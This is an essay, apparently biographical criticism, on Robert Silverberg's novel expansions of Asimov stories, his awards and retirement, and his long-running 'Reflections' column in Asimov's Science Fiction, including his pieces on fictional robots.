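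"Nightfall" appeared in *Astounding* in September 1941, when Asimov was twenty-one. It is set on a planet with six suns, where darkness falls only once in about two thousand years, when an eclipse hides the only sun then in the sky. The stars come out, and the people, who have never seen them, go mad and destroy their civilisation. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Asimov, Isaac* credits the original idea largely to the editor John W. Campbell, who disagreed with Emerson's line that men would adore the stars if they appeared one night in a thousand years.

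The novel *Nightfall*, based on Asimov's 1941 story, came out in 1990. Silverberg expanded the period before the eclipse, in which scientists slowly work out what is coming, and added a long final part about the survivors. He also gave the characters more depth and toned down some of the original's pulp style.

Few reviewers thought Asimov's story "Nightfall" needed to be expanded into a novel. Kirkus Reviews supposed that Asimov and Silverberg had their reasons for doing so. Publishers Weekly thought the greater length raised too many questions and found the novel "flabby" beside the original, and The Herald called it "a bloated expansion". Asimov Reviews, a fan's website, was kinder about the workmanship but objected to the last third, in which the villains turn out to mean well and their leader to be an image on television. It advised readers to skip the novel and read the story.

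Silverberg based the second book on Asimov's "The Ugly Little Boy" (1958), in which a company called Stasis, Inc. pulls a Neanderthal child out of the past and a nurse comes to love him. The novel appeared under the same title in the United States in 1992, and in Britain as *Child of Time*. This time Silverberg added a parallel plot about the boy's tribe and a subplot about the company's political opponents. He had been writing about prehistory for thirty years, but Asimov Reviews criticized the chapters about the tribe as extraneous.

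Silverberg told Horwich that he did nearly all of the writing on the three novels because Asimov's health was deteriorating. Asimov Reviews says that Silverberg wrote them entirely, while Asimov supervised and approved the work. The two accounts don't really conflict about who did what, but Asimov's health may not be the whole reason, since Greenberg had planned from the start to bring in another writer. Illness may explain why Asimov didn't write the additions himself, or why he contributed less than he might have.

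In *expanded short stories*, Manley (1993) asked an internet discussion group why anyone had lengthened the stories. One user replied that he enjoyed the books but that it seemed "a type of leeching by Silverberg". That is unfair, since Greenberg suggested the arrangement and Asimov approved the results. Readers who bought the books expecting new novels by Asimov perhaps had grounds for complaint, since Silverberg wrote them.

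### *The Positronic Man*

The third novel, *The Positronic Man*, is the best test of the method because Silverberg added the least to it. It expands Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man", which appeared in 1976 in *Stellar #2*, an anthology of new stories. The novel came out in Britain in 1992, the year Asimov died, and in the United States in November 1993.

A wealthy politician, Gerald Martin, receives a household robot, NDR-113, which the family calls Andrew. A manufacturing quirk has given Andrew's "positronic" brain (Asimov's invented term for the brains of his robots) abilities that no robot is supposed to have. He becomes a gifted woodcarver, then goes to court to win his freedom. He outlives the people he loves. He designs artificial organs and has them replace his metal parts until only the brain is left. He can't replace that, so he has to persuade the world's authorities to declare him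 human as he is, and he finally gives up his immortality to win that recognition.

Publishers Weekly's review of *The Positronic Man* (1993) notes that Silverberg followed Asimov's story step by step, keeping whole sentences and paragraphs and adding scenes between them. The reviewer at Asimov Reviews also found no new subplots and hardly any new characters, and thinks the book works for this reason. The same reviewer had read the first two novels out of duty and expected little of this one, but found it worthy of the original and in some respects better.

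Reviewing *The Positronic Man*, Publishers Weekly argued that nobody minds a thin background in a short story about what it means to be human, but that the lack of a convincing future world or well-developed characters is glaring in a novel. Kirkus Reviews found the book longer than the original story and not significantly better, and added that Asimov's last novel was bound to have an audience "even if he didn't actually write it".

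Silverberg probably could not have satisfied everyone. Reviewers called *Nightfall* bloated when he built up its world, and complained of thinness when he left Asimov's story alone. The problem was probably the commission, because none of the three original stories needed another two hundred pages. Each depends on a single idea and a strong ending, which is roughly what Silverberg himself thinks a short story should have.

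Silverberg did make one substantial change. Asimov Reviews complains that the emphasis moves from Andrew's wish to be human to his wish to be free of human control. This may be the part of the book most characteristic of Silverberg. The androids of *Tower of Glass* had also wanted emancipation, and he seems to have been more interested in an artificial being's freedom than in its resemblance to people. The change gives Andrew a clearer political grievance but makes his final sacrifice a little harder to understand, because a robot who mainly wants not to take orders could be content without anyone calling him a man.

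The novel did better with the public than with the trade reviewers. A film version, *Bicentennial Man*, came out in 1999 with Robin Williams as Andrew, and in 2001 the Japanese translation won a Seiun Award, Japan's equivalent of the Hugo. Silverberg told Horwich that he did not particularly like collaborating and was unlikely to do it again.

### The honours, and what the tally counts

By the end of the 1990s, much of Silverberg's best-known new work was as an editor. *Legends* (1998), for which he commissioned novellas from the most popular fantasy writers of the day, was a bestseller and won a Locus Award. In 2004, Lalumière thought that readers at the time probably knew Silverberg best for such anthologies.

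The Science Fiction Hall of Fame admitted Silverberg in 1999. SFWA lists him as its twenty-first Grand Master, with the honour conferred in 2003 and the ceremony in 2004. The ceremony took place that April at the Nebula Awards. A short biography further down the SFWA page gives the year as 2005, which can't be right, because SFWA's own list has Harlan Ellison as Grand Master for 2005 and Lalumière was writing about Silverberg's ceremony in October 2004.

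SFWA's officers choose the Grand Masters, according to the Science Fiction Awards Database's *SFWA Grand Master Award*, whereas the whole membership votes on the Nebulas. Lester del Rey and Frederik Pohl, who had told Silverberg that he was wasting his ability, both received the title before him.

Silverberg's other major awards are usually counted as four Hugos and five Nebulas. One Hugo was the 1956 prize for most promising new author, and the other three were for "Nightwings", "Gilgamesh in the Outback" and "Enter a Soldier". Four of the Nebulas were for works published from 1968 to 1974, and the fifth was for *Sailing to Byzantium*. Of the eight awards for individual works of fiction, only the Nebula for *A Time of Changes* was for a novel.

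The count leaves out a Retro Hugo, a prize that convention members award long afterwards for a year that had no Hugos. In 2001 they named Silverberg the best fan writer of 1950, when he was fifteen. Lists of the awards show that his anthology *Far Horizons* (1999) won a Locus Award, although The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction credits it with a Hugo.

### The last retirement

Silverberg had announced his earlier retirements, but the last one came so gradually that it is hard to date. When he spoke to Horwich in November 2000, he had been cutting back for about five years. He worked only in the mornings, from November to April, and felt less and less like writing. He was about to start a fairly short novel about a boy stranded on the wrong side of his planet by a civil war, and then planned to turn a set of existing stories into a book.

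That book was *Roma Eterna* (2003), a history of a Roman Empire that never fell, and Latham treats it as the end of Silverberg's career as a novelist. But the following year, Lalumière remarked that Silverberg kept hinting at retirement without ever retiring, and predicted more surprises.

Silverberg wrote some more stories, several of which earned award nominations between 2008 and 2011. But around 2010, when Remy interviewed him for the online magazine *Lightspeed*, he said he was writing very little and had no immediate plans to write more. He was reading, travelling and gardening. In 2015 he said he did not intend to write any more fiction. The Frumious Consortium's *Traveler of Worlds by Alvaro Zinos-Amaro* (2017), a review of a book of conversations with him, notes that he several times calls himself a former writer.

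Silverberg told Latham in 2020 that his creative energy had declined as he entered his seventies and that he had given up writing altogether, "this time permanently". He must have meant fiction, because he was still writing a regular column for *Asimov's Science Fiction*, where he had taken over Asimov's old place.

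## The "Reflections" column, 1978 to 2026

Silverberg started the column in 1978, the same year he returned to fiction, and was still writing it in 2026, long after he had stopped writing fiction. It first ran in the short-lived magazine *Galileo*. In 1981 he moved it to *Amazing Stories*, where Howard Browne had once bought his adventure stories every month. In 1994 he moved it to *Asimov's Science Fiction*, where he replaced Isaac Asimov, who had died two years earlier. He was presumably using the name "Reflections" by 1997, when he called his first collection of columns *Reflections and Refractions*. In a 2023 column he boasted of his "relentless punctuality" in writing it.

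In the same 2023 column he said that he had written for *Asimov's* every month since 1994 and had filled nearly four hundred issues. That can't be right. The magazine's *Archives* list his columns by title from 2005 on, at about ten a year up to 2016 and six a year since, or roughly 160 between the start of 2005 and the autumn of 2023. He would have needed more than twenty a year from 1994 to 2004 to reach nearly four hundred, but even a column in each of thirteen issues a year would bring the total to only about three hundred. The number makes better sense if it includes his columns in *Galileo* and *Amazing*, since six a year there would supply the missing hundred. *The Pleasure of Calculus* gives much the same figure for *Asimov's* alone, though Silverberg adds "I suppose".

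Silverberg has been a punctual columnist. The archives from 2005 to 2025 have only one gap, January 2012, which may be an error in the list. The annual index in *Asimov's Science Fiction* lists a column by him in all six issues of 2025. "The Pleasure of Calculus" probably dates from 2026, because it is not among those columns and it mentions the facts that have cluttered his mind over ninety years.

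The latest column the magazine has clearly announced is "Starting Out", a reminiscence that Asimov's Science Fiction's *Next Issue* (2026) lists for the September/October issue, on sale from 11 August. The front page of *Asimov's Science Fiction* (2026) was later dated November/December 2026 but still listed the July/August column, "One Thing Happens", so it is unclear whether Silverberg has a piece in the November/December issue.

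### An autobiography in instalments

The 2023 column, "Advertisements for Myself, Again", takes its title from Norman Mailer's *Advertisements for Myself* (1959), a miscellany in which Mailer introduced every piece with a note on its value. Silverberg points out that he, Mailer and Asimov were all Jewish boys from Brooklyn who went to elite colleges and began their careers early. He says he can't match the other two for fame or showing off, and calls himself "a quiet fellow, not exactly shy but certainly reserved".

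Silverberg describes the column as "a kind of ongoing autobiography of my life and mind", written in four-page instalments. He writes about whatever he likes, including his travels, his computer problems and his meetings with other writers, assuming readers will be interested. Three hundred columns of that length would total 1,200 pages, compared with the 2,121 he counts in Asimov's three volumes of memoirs.

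The column seems to be more about Silverberg's intellectual interests than his life. In "The Pleasure of Calculus" he lists astronomy, biology, geology, genetics, philology and paleontology among the sciences he has covered. The collections include pieces on trilobites, cloning, cuneiform and science-fiction conventions. He often returns to archaeology and ancient history, which he used to write books about, from "Decoding Cuneiform" in 2007 to "The Last Hittite" in 2017.

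Old science fiction comes up even more often, and he often uses an old story to introduce a subject. "The Multiplicity of Mermaids", which *Asimov's Science Fiction* ran in its first issue of 2026, begins with L. Sprague de Camp's "Nothing in the Rules" (1939), in which a swimming coach, tired of losing to a rival whose swimmer has webbed fingers, enters a mermaid in a competition.

Sixteen of the columns since 2005 have titles beginning with "Rereading". Their subjects include Robert Heinlein, Arthur C. Clarke, Philip K. Dick, Jack Vance and L. Ron Hubbard, who wrote for the pulps before he founded Scientology. Every writer Silverberg names in those titles was in print before his own "Gorgon Planet" appeared in 1954. He has not written a "Rereading Le Guin" or a "Rereading Ballard". Silverberg did much of his best work during the New Wave and edited some of its writers, so it is a little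 odd that the series leaves them out. Perhaps he thinks of rereading as going back to what he read when he was young.

### A rule for short stories

Silverberg has also used the column to share what he knows about writing. He adapted "One Thing Happens" from the introduction to a collection of his stories published about fifteen years earlier. He says his ideas on the subject had not changed, and he thought they might be useful to would-be writers. He starts with two "working definitions", quoted in Asimov's Science Fiction's *Current Issue Highlights* (2026): in a short story, "just one significant thing happens", and in a science-fiction short story, "just one extraordinary thing happens".

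The second rule differs by only one adjective, but it is much stricter. The event that shapes the story must also be what makes it science fiction, so a writer can't just move an ordinary plot to Mars. "Good News from the Vatican" fits this rule well, since the cardinals elect a robot as pope, and Asimov's "Nightfall" fits it even better.

"The Bicentennial Man" is harder to fit to the definition. Andrew's story has several turning points, and the oddest thing about him, the quirk in his brain, is there from the start. The definition could cover the story if a robot's becoming a man counted as the single extraordinary thing, but it would then be flexible enough to cover most novels too.

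Silverberg calls these working definitions, so they can allow a few exceptions. The definitions are probably more useful as advice than as a test, because a beginner can use them to decide what to leave out. Silverberg had to break the rule himself when he turned three of Asimov's stories into novels.

### The issue that came true

Silverberg's *Science Fiction Predicts the Future* (2025) is about a practical joke rather than the genre's record at prediction. In the autumn of 1949 he was a high-school sophomore who had been reading *Astounding* since the start of the year and buying back issues, three for a quarter, at a seedy second-hand shop in Brooklyn. When he opened the November issue, he already knew nearly all the titles on the contents page.

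Eventually he remembered why. He owned a copy of the November 1948 issue, which had a letter from Richard Hoen, a reader in Buffalo, congratulating the editor, John W. Campbell, on an issue dated a year in the future. Hoen had invented the stories, assigned them to the magazine's best writers and ranked them in order of merit. Campbell printed the letter and commented that Hoen must be on another time track.

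Campbell then set out to make the letter come true. He told Heinlein, A. E. van Vogt, Theodore Sturgeon, Lester del Rey and de Camp which titles to write. All five delivered, which impresses Silverberg because Sturgeon and del Rey later became notorious for missing deadlines. Campbell could not supply the story Hoen had liked best, by Don A. Stuart, because Stuart was his own pen name and he had given up fiction when he became an editor.

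Hoen had required both Heinlein's "Gulf" and a cover by Hubert Rogers, but Heinlein finished the story too late for Rogers to illustrate it. Campbell already had a Rogers cover for an Asimov serial, so he used that and ran two serials at once. A reader complained that Hoen had not predicted the Asimov serial.

Hoen, by then a twenty-year-old student, had forgotten his letter. He was surprised that Campbell had gathered so many notable writers in one issue, and a friend had to point out the coincidence. Once he had read the actual stories, he moved Sturgeon to first place in his ranking.

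Campbell never explained the joke in the issue, but he left a hint in his editorial. A desirable and practicable idea, he wrote, "has a chance of forcing itself into reality by its very existence", and he gave that issue as an example. It doesn't count as evidence of prophecy, because Campbell printed the prediction and could also order the stories. But it does illustrate one way science fiction might affect the future, by giving people with the means to build something an idea of what to build.

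Silverberg also speaks up for Campbell. He says people now remember Campbell mainly for the blunt right-wing views in his later editorials, and he wants them to know about Campbell's playful side as well. Silverberg had sold stories to Campbell since he was a student, so he is hardly neutral, but he doesn't deny or excuse the views.

"The Pleasure of Calculus" also has a misleading title, because Silverberg never studied calculus. It was optional in his last year of high school, and he skipped it. By then he was already sending stories to the magazines and having them rejected. He takes comfort from Asimov, who wrote books about algebra and numbers but could get no further than the beginnings of integral calculus.

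Most of the column is a survey of one family, the Benfords, several of whom are physicists. Silverberg asked them and a few others what they use calculus for. Dominic Benford, an astrophysicist, calls it an important tool in physics, astronomy and engineering. His sister Vanessa, a banker, has hardly used it since school and finds statistics more helpful. Silverberg never explains what calculus is, and says he doesn't try to explain subjects he knows nothing about. The piece is slight, but candid for someone who wrote so much popular nonfiction.

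### Robots and thinking machines

Silverberg says he was once an eager buyer of new machines, and in *Robert Silverberg's Reflections* (2016) he recalls owning an early video recorder, one of the first Walkmans and a pocket tape recorder for story ideas. Thinking machines are a recurring subject of the column, in pieces such as "A Logic Named Will" (2008) and "One Hundred Years of Robots" (2021).

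Silverberg began "Non-Asimovian Robots" (2015), in *Robert Silverberg's Reflections*, as a mock examination question asking readers to compare two passages. The first is Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which Asimov worked out in 1940 from a suggestion by Campbell. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. The second passage is from Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953), in which the American survivors of a nuclear war attack the victorious Russians with small robots called claws, weapons built to do what Asimov's first law forbids. One of them runs up a soldier's body and cuts his throat.

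In "With Folded Hands…" (2024), Silverberg discussed Jack Williamson's 1947 story of the same name, which he called "probably the best story ever written about robots". Its small black humanoids arrive in an American town offering free help, under a single directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They take over people's jobs and forbid anything that might be dangerous. To make people who resist happy, they operate on their brains. Their inventor tries to destroy them and fails. The robots do harm by protecting people, and their directive is close to the part of Asimov's first law that forbids letting people come to harm.

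Silverberg suggested that the second version of Elon Musk's humanoid robot Optimus was Williamson's invention made real, along with its worst drawbacks. The two are alike mostly in being human-shaped machines meant to do people's work for them. Williamson's humanoids are frightening because nobody can overrule them or switch them off, and a human shape doesn't give a robot that power.

Silverberg ranks this story of Williamson's above all others. Its humans have lost their freedom to the machines, whereas in Silverberg's own fiction, from *Tower of Glass* to *The Positronic Man*, it is usually the artificial people who need freeing.

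Silverberg and Bryan Thomas Schmidt also included Williamson's "With Folded Hands" in *Robots Through the Ages*, an anthology of robot stories by seventeen writers that goes back to Ambrose Bierce's tale of a chess-playing automaton. In its review, *Publishers Weekly* found Williamson's story the most chilling in the book.

### The collected columns

Underwood Books, a small Californian firm, published *Reflections and Refractions*, a collection of eighty-seven essays, in 1997. The earliest essay dates from 1973, five years before the column began. Nonstop Press of New York reissued the book in 2014 with seven more essays. Nonstop also published *Musings and Meditations*, which collects about ninety further essays, nearly all from *Asimov's* between 1995 and 2010. They include Silverberg's theory of how to construct a story and his own favourite, "E-Mail from Cthulhu".

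Both books went out of print, the first twice. Wildside Press, which prints copies to order, then reissued them, and Silverberg used most of the 2023 column to advertise the new editions. That year the NESFA Press published his 683-page *Living in the Future*, which, according to the publisher's description, combines pieces from the column with speeches, interviews and introductions to books.

These are all small presses, so the readership is probably modest, but publishers have kept issuing new editions. In the 1950s, Lester del Rey warned Silverberg that hack work for magazines earned money only once. The columns were also written for magazines, but some of them have now been through three editions.

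Silverberg concedes that some of his older columns "may seem ideologically obsolete today" and that science has overtaken others, though he doesn't say which. He still thinks most of them are well worth reading, and he takes the fact that the editors of *Asimov's* keep giving him space as evidence that the public agrees. That is some evidence, but editors might also be reluctant to drop a Grand Master who inherited his place from Isaac Asimov.
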